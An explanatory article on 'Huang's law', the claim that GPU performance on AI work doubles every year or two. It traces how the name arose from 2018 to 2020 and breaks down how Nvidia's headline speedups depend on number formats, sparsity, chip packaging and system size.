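# Huang's law: the origin, meaning and extrapolation of a claim about GPU performance in AI

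## GPUs, number formats and growth rates

Huang's law is the claim that the performance of graphics processing units (GPUs) on artificial intelligence work more than doubles every two years or, in some versions, every year. It is named after Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, and echoes Moore's law, the older observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Both describe what an industry has achieved so far and are not physical laws. Huang's law may describe a lasting trend, or a run of improvements many of which chip designers can make only once. Which it is depends a good deal on what a GPU's advertised speed measures.

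### What a GPU does

A computer's central processing unit (CPU) runs a sequence of instructions, called a thread, as fast as it can, and handles a few tens of threads at a time. A GPU runs thousands. Each thread runs more slowly than it would on a CPU, but the chip does far more work per second in total. GPUs achieve this by devoting a larger share of their transistors to arithmetic, and a smaller share to storing data close at hand and controlling the flow of instructions, according to Nvidia's guide to CUDA, the software platform that opened its GPUs to work other than graphics in 2006. The design comes from 3D graphics, where the same short calculation must run for every point of an image and the points hardly depend on one another.

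Neural networks suit such a chip because nearly all their arithmetic is of one repetitive kind. A typical layer takes in a list of numbers and produces another list, in which each number is a weighted sum of all the inputs. The weights are the parameters that the network learns. If the weights are put in one matrix and the inputs in another, with a column for each example, the whole layer becomes a single matrix multiplication. Nvidia's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* explains that multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix gives M × N results, each of which takes K multiplications and K additions, for a total of 2 × M × N × K operations. For two square matrices with 8,192 rows and columns, that is about 1.1 trillion operations, spread over 67 million results that a GPU can compute independently.

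Doubling the side length of two square matrices multiplies the arithmetic needed to multiply them by eight but the data by only four, so with larger matrices the chip does more arithmetic for each number it fetches from memory. This helps because fetching is the slow part. Memory cells respond in tens of nanoseconds, as the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis point out, while transistors switch in less than one. The online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, in its chapter *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, gives this as a large part of the reason developers use networks dominated by matrix multiplication. GPUs therefore suit neural networks partly because developers chose networks that GPUs could run fast.

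### Training and inference

Training sets a model's parameters by running examples through it and correcting its errors. Inference is the use of the finished model. For a language model, both work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Running a token forward through the network takes 2 operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how the error would change if each parameter changed. This requires two matrix multiplications for every one in the forward pass, adding 4 operations per parameter. A model with 10 billion parameters therefore needs about 20 billion operations per token in inference and 60 billion in training. These estimates leave out attention, the step in which a transformer (the standard design for language models) compares tokens with each other. According to How To Scale Your Model, attention begins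 to dominate the computation in training at around 64,000 tokens of text for a large model, and at fewer for small ones.

Training and inference also make heavy use of different parts of the chip. In training, many tokens pass through the network together, the matrices are large and nearly square, and arithmetic speed is usually the limit. When a model generates text, each new token depends on the one before it, so the chip must fetch the weights from memory at every step and does little arithmetic with them. *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (2024) classes most of the matrix work in training as limited by computation and most of it in token-by-token generation as limited by memory.

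The size of the effect is easy to underrate. Nvidia's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* takes a layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs. With 512 examples at once, the layer performs 315 operations for each byte it moves; with one example, it performs 1. The V100, Nvidia's main data-centre chip of 2017, could perform about 139 operations in the time it took to fetch one byte from its main memory. In the second case, then, the arithmetic circuits would stand idle more than 99% of the time, and doubling their speed would gain nothing. (Companies that run AI services get round this in part by grouping the requests of many users.)

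### Peak speed and delivered speed

A chip's arithmetic speed is usually measured in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s. A teraFLOP/s is a trillion FLOP/s, and a petaFLOP/s is a thousand trillion. The figure on a specification sheet is a peak that engineers calculate without running a program. Nvidia's A100 chip of 2020 has 108 processing blocks, each able to start 1,024 multiply-and-add steps on 16-bit numbers per clock cycle, and its clock runs at 1.41 billion cycles per second. Counting each step as two operations gives 312 teraFLOP/s.

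The A100 reaches that number with its tensor cores. A tensor core is a circuit that multiplies small matrices, such as 4 × 4 blocks of numbers, in one instruction, while an ordinary GPU core multiplies and adds one pair of numbers at a time. Nvidia introduced tensor cores in 2017. They speed up only work that programmers can express in matrix blocks, so the ordinary cores still do tasks like adding two lists of numbers.

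Real programs run well below a chip's peak speed. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) gives a range of 20% to 70% of peak for training. Some of the shortfall comes from steps such as rescaling and adding, which involve little arithmetic but move a lot of data. In *Data Movement Is All You Need* (2020), Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues timed one layer of the language model BERT on V100 chips. Matrix multiplication made up 99.8% of the operations but took only 61% of the time, so even infinitely fast tensor cores would have made the layer only about 2.6 times faster. The team sped the layer up by 30% over a standard software framework on the same hardware, mostly by merging steps and rearranging data so that fewer intermediate results had to travel to and from memory. Later software reduces data movement further, so the 61% figure is dated, but a rise in peak FLOP/s is still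 an upper bound on what users gain from faster arithmetic.

### Number formats

A number format sets how many bits a chip uses to store each number. FP32 uses 32 bits, FP16 uses 16, FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4. "FP" stands for floating point, a binary version of scientific notation in which some bits hold the digits and others the position of the point. Formats with more bits are more precise, but as Epoch AI notes, they need more storage and computation, and AI developers have been moving to shorter ones. Shorter numbers take less time to fetch and need smaller circuits, so more circuits fit on a chip.

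The nearest FP16 value to π (3.14159...) is 3.140625, an error of 0.03%. FP4 can represent only eight non-negative values, which the cloud company Modal lists as 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, so π is rounded to 3, an error of 4.5%.

FP4 has so few values that it would be useless for most networks unless groups of numbers shared a scaling factor. In NVFP4, Nvidia's version, every 16 numbers share one factor stored in 8 bits; MXFP4, a rival format, has a coarser factor for every 32, according to Nvidia's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit*. If the largest number in a group is 60, a factor of 10 turns the available values into 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40 and 60. A 2 in the same group then rounds to 0. The factor also takes up space. Sixteen 4-bit numbers and one 8-bit factor average 4.5 bits per number, which is why Nvidia's *Introducing NVFP4 for Efficient and Accurate Low-Precision Inference* gives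 a memory saving of about 3.5 times over FP16 rather than 4. In Nvidia's tests on the language model DeepSeek-R1, moving from FP8 to NVFP4 reduced accuracy by 1% or less.

Structured sparsity is a separate way to raise the count of operations per second. Developers set weights to zero in a regular pattern, commonly two in every group of four, and the chip skips them. Nvidia has usually advertised this as doubling the speed, because it counts the skipped operations as performed. Engineers call a figure that excludes the skipped operations "dense".

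How much the choice of format matters is plain from the figures that Nvidia publishes for Rubin, its GPU of 2026.

| Format on one Rubin GPU | Peak speed (teraFLOP/s) | Multiple of FP32 |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 130 | 1 |
| TF32 (a 19-bit format for tensor cores) | 2,000 | 15 |
| FP16 | 4,000 | 31 |
| FP8 | 17,500 | 135 |
| NVFP4, dense | 35,000 | 269 |
| NVFP4, with sparsity | 50,000 | 385 |

All six figures describe the same chip. The steps between them are uneven because designers decide how much circuitry each format gets. Moving from FP16 to FP8 halves the bits and more than quadruples the speed, but halving the bits again, to dense FP4, only doubles it. Sparsity adds 43% on this chip, compared with the usual 100%. Nvidia uses the last figure as its headline number, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference*. Comparing that figure with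 an older chip's FP32 speed would measure a change of format along with any change in the hardware.

The faster formats also make peak performance harder to reach. Nvidia's figures imply that Rubin can perform about 1,800 dense FP4 operations in the time it takes to fetch a byte from memory, while the V100 could perform 139 in FP16. A byte holds between three and four times as many numbers in FP4 as in FP16, which offsets part of the increase. A program still has to do nearly four times as much arithmetic with each number it fetches to reach Rubin's peak as it did to reach the V100's.

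### Process nodes and chip generations

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing technology. Nodes are named as lengths in nanometres, such as 28nm or 4nm. A smaller number means more transistors fit into the same area, although the length no longer corresponds to any particular part of the transistor. Nvidia designs its chips, and other companies, chiefly TSMC of Taiwan, make them. A new GPU generation does not always use a new node. For example, Nvidia's Kepler and first Maxwell chips both used 28nm.

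Nvidia names each generation of its designs after a scientist or mathematician. The years below are those in which the generation first appeared.

| Generation | Year | Typical data-centre chip |
|---|---|---|
| Kepler | 2012 | K40 |
| Maxwell | 2014 | M40 |
| Pascal | 2016 | P100 |
| Volta | 2017 | V100 |
| Turing | 2018 | T4 |
| Ampere | 2020 | A100 |
| Hopper | 2022 | H100 |
| Blackwell | 2024 | B200 |
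| Rubin | 2026 | Rubin GPU |

The list is less regular than it looks. The M40 reached data centres only in late 2015, more than a year after the first Maxwell graphics cards. The T4 was a small 70-watt card, much slower than the V100, so Turing does not really belong in a series of flagship chips. The size of "one GPU" has also changed. Since Blackwell, Nvidia has joined two dies (separate pieces of silicon) in one package and sold them as a single GPU. Rubin is already selling in volume. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reported the first large quarter of sales for the systems built around it.

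### Growth rates

Claims about GPU progress come in several forms, such as "25 times in five years" or "doubling every two years". Two formulas convert one form into another:

annual factor = (total factor)^(1/years)

doubling time = years × ln 2 / ln(total factor)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that some quantity grows 20-fold in six years. The annual factor is 20^(1/6), or about 1.65, which means growth of 65% a year. The doubling time is 6 × 0.693 / 2.996, or about 1.39 years, just under 17 months.

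Both formulas use only the first value, the last value and the time between them, so the results depend on whether one dates a chip from its announcement or its first deliveries. If the same 20-fold growth took seven years, the annual factor would fall to 1.53 and the doubling time would lengthen to 1.62 years. The formulas also do not reflect the path between the two values. A quantity that grew 20-fold in the first year and then stayed flat for five has the same average annual factor as one that grew steadily throughout, though nobody would expect the two to grow at the same rate in year seven.

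Small differences in doubling time lead to very large differences in growth over a decade. A quantity that doubles every year becomes 1,024 (2^10) times as large in ten years, while one that doubles every two years becomes 32 (2^5) times as large.

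## How the name arose, 2018 to 2020

Both of those rates, doubling every year and doubling every two years, have been called Huang's law. In 2018 Huang described a speed-up and called it a law, but he didn't name it or give a doubling time. Journalists did both, and Nvidia then adopted the name but used a faster rate.

### Huang's keynote of March 2018

Huang gave the speech on 27 March 2018 in San Jose, at Nvidia's annual GPU Technology Conference (GTC). Nvidia lists it for investors as *GTC 2018 Keynote* (2018). According to a partial transcript in The Chip Letter, a chip industry newsletter, he said Nvidia's GPUs had made molecular dynamics simulations 25 times faster in five years, compared with ten times under Moore's law. "There's a new law going on," he said, "it's a supercharged law." Growth of 25 times in five years is about 1.90 times a year (25^(1/5)), or a doubling every 13 months.

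Molecular dynamics programs, which chemists and drug researchers use to calculate how atoms and molecules move, are not AI. Even "molecular dynamics" was a loose description, because Nvidia's recap of the conference plotted the trend from 2013 to 2018 using the measured performance of eight scientific programs, and only three of them (Amber, LAMMPS and NAMD) are mainly for molecular dynamics. The others include MILC, which physicists use to study the force that binds quarks together, and SPECFEM3D, which models seismic waves. Programs like these mostly need 32-bit or 64-bit numbers, so tensor cores and short number formats probably contributed little to their speed-up.

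The 25-fold gain included improvements in software as well as hardware. "The innovation isn't just about chips," Huang said at the conference. "It's about the entire stack." In a brochure from the same year, on a page headed "A Supercharged Law", Nvidia described a law that extends from the GPU through system design, system software and algorithms to the finished application.

Nvidia had made a similar case in a 2017 keynote slide, in which it put the growth of GPU computing performance at a factor of 1.5 a year, or a doubling about every 20 months. The slide concerned GPU computing in general, so the higher figure of 1.9 in 2018 does not show that progress had sped up.

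Within days, press coverage no longer limited the claim to scientific simulations. On 29 March the trade journalist Ben Moore (2018) reported in *GTC18* that Nvidia had increased the power of supercomputers 25 times. By 3 April the claim in Fudzilla's *Move over Moore's Law* (2018) was simply that Nvidia's GPUs were 25 times faster than five years earlier.

### The AlexNet comparison

Huang's AI example was AlexNet, the image-recognition network with which Alex Krizhevsky and two colleagues won the ImageNet competition in 2012, a result that persuaded many researchers to take up deep learning. Krizhevsky had trained it for six days on two GTX 580s, Nvidia graphics cards for video games. The DGX-2, a server Huang unveiled in the same keynote, could train it in 18 minutes. He called this 500 times faster and attributed the speedup to "some kind of super-charged law", as quoted in BigDATAwire's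 *Reporter's Notebook* (2018).

Six days is 8,640 minutes, so the exact ratio is 8,640 / 18 = 480. But the DGX-2 contains 16 V100 chips, eight times as many GPUs as Krizhevsky had, so the speedup per GPU is about 60 times. This estimate is rough because GPUs that train a network together have to exchange results, and 16 of them rarely do 16 times the work of one. A single V100 may therefore have been somewhat more than 60 times as fast as a single GTX 580.

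Over Huang's five years, a 480-fold gain works out to 3.4 times a year and a 60-fold gain to 2.3 times a year. But those five years start roughly at Krizhevsky's success, when the GTX 580 was already an old card. It had gone on sale in late 2010, about seven years before the V100 reached customers, and a 60-fold gain over seven years is about 1.8 times a year. Huang's AI example therefore gives nearly the same rate as his scientific simulations once the extra GPUs are excluded and the hardware is dated by its release.

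Part of even that gain came from software, since Krizhevsky had written his own GPU code and his successors had libraries that Nvidia's engineers had spent years tuning. This would not have bothered Huang, who was selling hardware and software together, but it means that the figure of 500 does not measure the chip alone.

### Perry's article and its first readers

Tekla Perry, a journalist at the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, covered the conference and named the claim in her headline, "Move Over, Moore's Law: Make Way for Huang's Law". She noted that Huang had not used the name himself and guessed that he would leave that to others, as Gordon Moore had done. The article appeared within six days of the keynote, since Perry (2018) posted a summary of it, *Move Over Moore's Law, Make Way For Huang's Law*, to the technology forum Slashdot on 2 April.

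Perry's summary includes the 25-fold figure and Huang's argument that it was time to count advances in architecture, interconnects, memory technology and algorithms as well as in the circuits on a chip. It gives no doubling time, and one Slashdot reader worked out the 13 months himself. Another objected to calling such things laws, since they were functions fitted to a short stretch of data and had no power to predict. A third said that the DGX-2 was 500 times more expensive than two GTX 580s as well as 500 times faster. At list prices the ratio was nearer 400, with the server at $399,000 and the two cards at about $1,000 together, but nearly all of the gain in AlexNet's training time had still come with a matching rise in the price of the equipment. Fudzilla complained that Huang had given a lot of numbers without stating a law, and said of the name, "we doubt it will catch on".

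### Ramsundar's essay

The first extended discussion to take the idea seriously came from outside Nvidia. On 7 April 2018, Bharath Ramsundar (2018), who had co-written a textbook on Google's machine-learning software TensorFlow, credited the term to IEEE Spectrum in *The Advent of Huang's Law* and described how he had changed his mind. He had heard Huang make a similar case at Stanford a couple of years earlier but had not taken it seriously, because Nvidia had "a very strong financial incentive" to argue it.

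Ramsundar was persuaded less by any single benchmark than by seeing old code run faster without being rewritten. Programmers had been used to this while Moore's law was delivering faster processors, but it had mostly stopped. He saw it happening again with neural networks, where code written for an early version of TensorFlow ran faster on the latest GPU with the latest version of the software. Researchers could by then train a large image network on ImageNet in 22 minutes, compared with a week for the original models, but he called this comparison unfair because the newer work also used more hardware and better algorithms.

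Ramsundar gave no growth rate. He expected scaling of this kind to drive computer science "for at least the next decade or so", and he extended the idea beyond Nvidia to Google's AI chips and Bitmain's custom chips for mining cryptocurrency. But he wrote that no data suggested this scaling would match the influence of Moore's law, which had run for more than 50 years, and that it was unclear when better chip architecture would stop yielding gains. He suspected that those gains would be limited without advances in the underlying physics, though far larger than people had previously thought.

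Huang, meanwhile, kept using the idea without the name. In Taiwan in May 2018 he announced "a new law in town", under which anyone able and willing to optimise the whole stack could achieve very fast improvement. Tech Monitor's report of the speech also gives a new rate, with GPU computing power growing 20-fold in less than a decade, or 1.7 times a year. These figures are consistent only if the growth took about five and a half years; over a full decade, 20-fold growth would be 1.35 times a year.

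### Mims's column of September 2020

Christopher Mims (2020) brought the name to a wide readership in *Huang's Law Is the New Moore's Law, and Explains Why Nvidia Wants Arm*, a column published in the Wall Street Journal on 19 September 2020. That month, Nvidia agreed to buy Arm, whose processor designs are used in most of the world's phones, for $40 billion, though it abandoned the purchase in 2022. Mims wrote that Moore's law had slowed, but that a different law, which he called "Huang's Law", had arisen and might matter as much over the next half century.

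Mims defined Huang's law as the observation that the chips that power AI "more than double in performance every two years", through both hardware and software. His evidence came from Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, who said that the performance of Nvidia's chips had increased 317 times between November 2012 and May 2020 for "an important class of AI calculations". This phrase refers to inference on a single GPU. Mims concluded that performance had on average more than doubled every year.

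The arithmetic is right. The period is seven and a half years, and 317^(1/7.5) is about 2.15, which gives a doubling time of just under 11 months. But Mims's definition uses a slower rate, doubling every two years. Over seven and a half years, that rate multiplies performance by 13, while doubling every year multiplies it by 181. The two statements do not contradict each other, because anything that more than doubles in one year also more than doubles in two. As a forecast, though, the definition would be satisfied by far slower progress than Mims's evidence showed, and later writers could cite the same column for either rate.

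The column also covers hardware other than GPUs, including the AI circuits that Apple had put in its phones in 2017 and Arm's smallest chips, which could run on a watch battery. Mims used this broader scope to connect the law to the purchase. Nvidia had a near monopoly on AI processing in data centres, but the work was moving onto devices. Nexar, a maker of dashboard cameras, had cut the share of its processing done in the cloud from 40% to 15% in two years, and Arm-based chips in phones now did much of the rest. Mims suggested that Nvidia's own type of AI processing might be losing its appeal in some applications.

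Mims acknowledged several weaknesses in the claim. He wrote that the exact pace was hard to establish and that the industry had not agreed on what "performance" meant, although a consortium of companies and universities was working on a common measure. The extra speed also could not help with everything. Xiaodi Hou, co-founder of the self-driving truck company TuSimple, said that performance on his Nvidia systems was doubling every year, but that most of the code in a self-driving system still needed a CPU. Dally conceded that the parts of a calculation that engineers cannot speed up become the bottleneck. Steve Roddy, a marketing executive at Arm, said that the law might stop holding within a decade.

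One of these caveats may not concern chip speed. As a slower alternative to Dally's figure, Mims cited the research company OpenAI for a doubling roughly every year and a half on a classic image-recognition test. This closely resembles a result OpenAI had published that year. According to The Chip Letter, OpenAI found that the amount of computation needed to train a network to AlexNet's level had halved every 16 months. If that is the result Mims meant, it measures improvements in algorithms, not chips. The column would then contain no independent measurement of chip speed, because its other performance figures came from Nvidia, an Nvidia customer and the company Nvidia was about to buy.

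### Who coined the name

Mims wrote as though the name were new, and the Journal's subheading described a law "which we named for the CEO of Nvidia". Others accepted this. HotHardware's *Advancing AI And 'Huang's Law' Could Be Why NVIDIA Moved To Acquire Arm*, published the day after the column, says Mims coined the term. But HotHardware's *You've Heard Of Moore's Law For CPUs*, published in 2023, says Dally proposed the law at a conference in August of that year.

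Perry coined the term and Mims popularised it, as Rick Merritt also says in *Heeding Huang's Law* (2023), on Nvidia's own blog. Her headline came nearly two and a half years before his column, and Fudzilla and Ramsundar had both repeated the name within a week of the headline. Mims may well have arrived at it independently, since naming a successor to Moore's law after the head of Nvidia is a fairly obvious idea. His column spread quickly, and within days Joel Hruska of the website ExtremeTech had written a rebuttal.

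### Nvidia adopts the name

By December 2020, Nvidia itself was using the name. In his keynote at GTC China, an online event, Dally presented his research group's projects as ways to keep Huang's law going. Rick Merritt, in the company's account of the speech, *NVIDIA Chief Scientist Highlights New AI Research in GTC Keynote* (2020), defined the law as the prediction "that GPUs will double AI performance every year".

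Mims had described a trend in AI chips of all kinds, with a doubling time of two years or less. Nvidia's version is a prediction that covers only GPUs and sets the doubling time at one year. The caption to Dally's chart narrows the claim further, to performance on AI inference. This excludes training, which was the subject of Huang's AlexNet example, and the scientific simulations behind the original 25-fold figure.

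| Date | Source of the claim | What grew | Claim | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | Huang | Scientific simulations | 25 times in 5 years | 1.9 times | 13 months |
| March 2018 | Huang | AlexNet training, whole system | 480 times in 5 years | 3.4 times | 7 months |
| May 2018 | Huang | GPU computing power | 1.7 times a year | 1.7 times | 16 months |
| September 2020 | Mims | AI chips | More than double in 2 years | Over 1.4 times | Under 24 months |
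| September 2020 | Dally | A class of AI calculations | 317 times in 7.5 years | 2.15 times | 11 months |
| December 2020 | Nvidia | AI performance of GPUs | Double every year | 2 times | 12 months |

Dally called Huang's law "the metric that matters" and expected it to continue for the foreseeable future. He described three projects in support, but only MAGNet, a chip design tool, bore directly on the speed of a single chip. It had generated an inference chip that, in simulation, performed 100 trillion operations per second per watt, more than ten times the efficiency of commercial chips. Legate was software that let a program written for one GPU run on thousands. The third project aimed to replace the electrical links between GPUs with optical ones. Dally could see how to double the speed of Nvidia's existing links, and perhaps to double it again, before electrical signalling "runs out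 of gas".

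## What "performance" means in the claim

Two of the three projects that Dally presented in 2020 would have helped many GPUs work together, and whether that counts towards Huang's law depends on what "performance" means. A growth rate is hard to interpret unless the person quoting it specifies four things. The first is the unit being measured, which could be a die, a package (which may hold several dies), a server, a rack or a whole data centre. The second is the operation, including the number format and whether the figure includes structured sparsity. The third is whether the speed is a calculated peak or what a real program achieves. The fourth is whether the comparison holds price constant, or power, or neither.

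### The make-up of the 317-fold gain

The 317-fold gain in Mims's column depends heavily on the choice of operation. *Logarithmic Numbers and Asynchronous Accumulators* (Dally, 2021) charts it as "single-chip inference performance" for six Nvidia GPUs, rising from 3.94 for the K20X in 2012 to 1,248 for the A100 in 2020. The chart's axis is in trillions of operations per second on 8-bit integers (INT8), a format in which many trained networks can run.

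But the K20X's figure is for FP32. Nvidia's *Tesla K20X GPU Accelerator* (2013) lists 2,688 cores and a clock speed of 732 million cycles per second. At two operations per core per cycle, that comes to 3.94 trillion operations per second, and Nvidia's data sheet (2013) gives the FP32 peak as 3.95 trillion. The A100's figure of 1,248 trillion is its INT8 peak with sparsity, according to Nvidia's data sheet for that chip. The ratio of 317 therefore compares a dense 32-bit peak with a sparse 8-bit one. The A100's other listed speeds can be used to split this ratio into steps.

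| Chip and operation | Peak (trillion operations per second) | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| K20X, FP32 | 3.94 | |
| A100, FP32 | 19.5 | 4.9 times |
| A100, FP16 on tensor cores | 312 | 16 times |
| A100, INT8 on tensor cores | 624 | 2 times |
| A100, INT8 with sparsity | 1,248 | 2 times |

A buyer who moved an unchanged FP32 program from a K20X to an A100 would have had about 4.9 times the peak arithmetic throughput. Over seven and a half years, that is a gain of 24% a year, or a doubling every 3.3 years, which is slower than even the slower version of Huang's law. A program limited by memory could have gained a little more, because memory bandwidth rose 6.2 times, from 250 to 1,555 gigabytes per second. The A100 also draws up to 400 watts, compared with 235 for the K20X, so FP32 arithmetic per watt rose only 2.9 times.

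Some buyers would have gained much more speed with little effort. The A100's tensor cores can take FP32 data and process it in the shorter TF32 format, at up to 156 teraFLOP/s. A program that spent nearly all its time multiplying matrices and could tolerate the lower precision might have run up to 40 times faster on an A100 than on a K20X.

There is also a good argument for Dally's comparison. Developers ran neural networks on the K20X in FP32 because the chip had no faster format. A company that sorts photographs cares how many it can sort per second, so the extra speed is a real gain if 8-bit numbers give the right labels. Counting sparsity is harder to defend, since the developer must first remove half the network's weights. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) say in *NVIDIA GTC 2025*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, that no one uses it. Without sparsity, the gain is 158 times, or 1.96 times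 a year. Dally's claim that performance roughly doubles each year therefore holds without sparsity, but not if performance is measured in FP32.

### The claims since 2020

Dally has extended the same chart twice. In *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), presented at the Hot Chips conference that August, he reported a gain of 1,000 times in ten years, using the H100's FP8 peak with sparsity. Without sparsity, that peak is half as high. In a lecture at the National University of Singapore, part of the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), he extended the chart to Blackwell and NVFP4 and reported a gain of 5,000 times in 12 years.

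Huang's claims are looser. In January 2025 he told the news site TechCrunch that Nvidia's systems were "progressing way faster than Moore's Law", and that its chips had improved a thousandfold in a decade. Slashdot's *Nvidia's Huang Says His AI Chips Are Improving Faster Than Moore's Law* quotes the interview as describing Moore's law as a yearly doubling, and readers pointed out that ten yearly doublings give a factor of 1,024, about the gain Huang claimed. The usual two-year doubling gives a factor of 32 over a decade. TechSpot reported that Huang also cited a new data-centre product that Nvidia said was over 30 times faster at inference than the previous generation.

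Huang claimed the largest gains in March 2026, in *NVIDIA GTC 2026 Keynote with Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026): 35-fold in one generation, 350-fold in two years and 40-million-fold in ten years.

| Date | Speaker | Claim | What it compares | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Dally | 317 times in 8 years | Chip peak, FP32 to sparse INT8 | 2.1 times | 12 months |
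| August 2023 | Dally | 1,000 times in 10 years | Chip peak, FP32 to sparse FP8 | 2.0 times | 12 months |
| January 2025 | Huang | 1,000 times in 10 years | "Chips", operation not stated | 2.0 times | 12 months |
| March 2026 | Huang | 35 to 50 times in one generation | Tokens per watt, Hopper to a Blackwell rack | 5.9 to 7.1 times, if a generation takes two years | 4 to 5 months |
| March 2026 | Huang | 350 times in 2 years | Tokens per second from a one-gigawatt site | 19 times | 3 months |
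| March 2026 | Huang | 40 million times in 10 years | "Compute", unit not stated | 5.8 times | 5 months |
| 2026 | Dally | 5,000 times in 12 years | GPU package peak, FP32 to sparse NVFP4 | 2.0 times | 12 months |

Dally's three figures all imply a doubling about once a year. Huang's much faster 2026 rates measure other things, so they do not show that this pace has increased.

The 35-fold gain, for example, holds power constant and counts tokens instead of arithmetic operations. Huang's chart plots a data centre's total output against the speed at which each user receives tokens. Grouping many users' requests raises total output but slows the service to each user, so the ratio between two systems depends on the speed at which they are compared. Huang took the 35 from the part of the curve where he expects AI companies to earn most of their money. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, whose firm had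 run the tests, put the gain at 50-fold. At still higher speeds, where Hopper could hardly serve anyone, the ratio could be arbitrarily large. But in Huang's hypothetical case of an operator dividing a gigawatt equally among four price tiers, Blackwell brought in only five times as much revenue as Hopper.

### From a server to a rack

The keynote also gives the peak speeds of two machines ten years apart. The DGX-1, a server from 2016, performed 170 teraFLOP/s. Nvidia's *Rendering on the World's First Supercomputer in a Box* (2016) specifies that this is in FP16 and comes from eight P100 GPUs. The Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack from 2026, performs 3.6 exaFLOP/s (3.6 million teraFLOP/s). It has 72 GPUs, each rated at 50 petaFLOP/s in NVFP4 according to Wccftech. The rack's total is about 21,000 times the server's, but the rack has nine times as many GPUs, so the gain per GPU package is about 2,350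 times. The gain is smaller still when both machines are compared in the same number format.

| Comparison of the same two machines | Ratio | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Rack and server, as advertised | 21,200 | 2.7 times |
| One GPU package, as advertised | 2,350 | 2.2 times |
| One package, dense NVFP4 and FP16 | 1,650 | 2.1 times |
| One package, FP16 on both | 188 | 1.7 times |
| One die, FP16 on both | 94 | 1.6 times |
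| One package, FP32 on both | 12 | 1.3 times |

All of these ratios are correct, although the largest is over 1,700 times the smallest. The two FP16 rows still include a change in circuitry, because the P100 had no tensor cores.

None of the six rows is adjusted for power use either. The DGX-1 needed at most 3.2 kilowatts. Patel and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a Rubin GPU would draw 1,800 watts, so the 72 GPUs alone would need 130 kilowatts, about 40 times as much. Counting only that GPU power, the advertised gain per watt would be about 520 times, or 1.9 times a year. The rack's CPUs and switches also use power, so the true gain would be lower.

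The 40 million is much harder to account for. Multiplying it by the DGX-1's 170 teraFLOP/s gives 6,800 exaFLOP/s, the combined peak of about 1,900 Vera Rubin racks with 136,000 GPUs. In the video that contains the claim, Huang applies the figure to a platform of seven kinds of chip and five kinds of rack, and does not explain how Nvidia arrived at it. The other kinds of rack cannot plausibly account for a factor of 1,900. One of them holds Groq 3 chips, which Nvidia builds with technology licensed from Groq. Wccftech lists each chip at 1.2 petaFLOP/s in FP8, compared with 17.5 for a Rubin GPU.

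The two remaining explanations are that the 40 million compares one server with a large data centre, or that it measures something other than peak arithmetic, such as token output, which would include gains from software and model design. Dally's lecture makes the first seem more likely. He said that the computation needed to train a leading model had grown 10 million times since AlexNet, and attributed a factor of about 5,000 to faster GPUs and 2,000 to using more of them at once. If the 40 million works the same way, GPUs that are 2,350 times faster account for part of it, and the remaining factor of about 17,000 comes from using more GPUs.

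### Counting conventions

Patel and colleagues use the term "Jensen math" for three habits behind Nvidia's figures. Nvidia quotes arithmetic speeds with sparsity, so an H100 with a dense FP16 peak of 989 teraFLOP/s is listed at 1,979. It adds together the two directions of a link between GPUs, so 900 gigabytes per second each way becomes 1.8 terabytes per second. It was also going to count dies as GPUs, beginning with Rubin. The first Rubin rack was to be called NVL144, although it held 72 packages, the same number as the Blackwell rack.

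Nvidia dropped the last of these in 2026, when the rack went on sale as the NVL72, with "GPU" again meaning a package. Huang likewise described the later Kyber rack as having 144 GPUs, where the 2025 roadmap had counted 576 dies. Counting packages makes the number of GPUs in a rack smaller and the rating of each GPU higher. If Nvidia had continued to count dies, a Rubin GPU would be rated at 25 petaFLOP/s instead of 50, and its gain over the P100 would be half as large. Counting dies is therefore the stricter way to track the progress of "a GPU". Dally acknowledged the problem in Singapore, saying "we kind of cheated a little bit" when he explained that part of the 5,000-fold gain came from putting two dies in a Blackwell GPU.

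Nvidia still counts link bandwidth in both directions. The keynote's figure of 260 terabytes per second for the rack comes from multiplying 72 by 3.6 terabytes per second, the two-way bandwidth of one Rubin GPU.

Nvidia also still counts sparsity in its performance figures, but no longer consistently. Patel and colleagues had expected Rubin to reach 50 petaFLOP/s in dense NVFP4, but the dense figure turned out to be 35, and Nvidia advertises 50 for inference. At the launch in January 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that the higher figure was five times Blackwell's speed, which puts Blackwell at 10 petaFLOP/s. Dally's 5,000-fold gain, which starts from 4 teraFLOP/s, puts Blackwell at 20 because he includes a factor of two for sparsity. Nvidia's fivefold gain therefore compares Rubin's higher figure with Blackwell's dense one. The gain is 3.5 times if dense figures are used for both chips.

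Speedups measured from different baselines cannot be multiplied. Multiplying Dally's 5,000 by Nvidia's five would make Rubin 25,000 times as fast as the K20X, but dividing Rubin's 50 petaFLOP/s by the K20X's 4 teraFLOP/s gives 12,500.

### Delivered speed

A fivefold increase in a machine's peak speed rarely makes programs run five times faster. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), a technical blog post written before the racks shipped, hypothesizes that most programs will run 1.5 to 2 times faster than on the GB300 NVL72, the later and faster of the two Blackwell racks, unless developers adapt them. This estimate looks less pessimistic when compared with the increase in peak speed over the same baseline. In Nvidia's comparison, the GB300 has 50% more dense FP4 speed than the GB200, so dense peak speed rises only about 2.3 times from the GB300 to Rubin.

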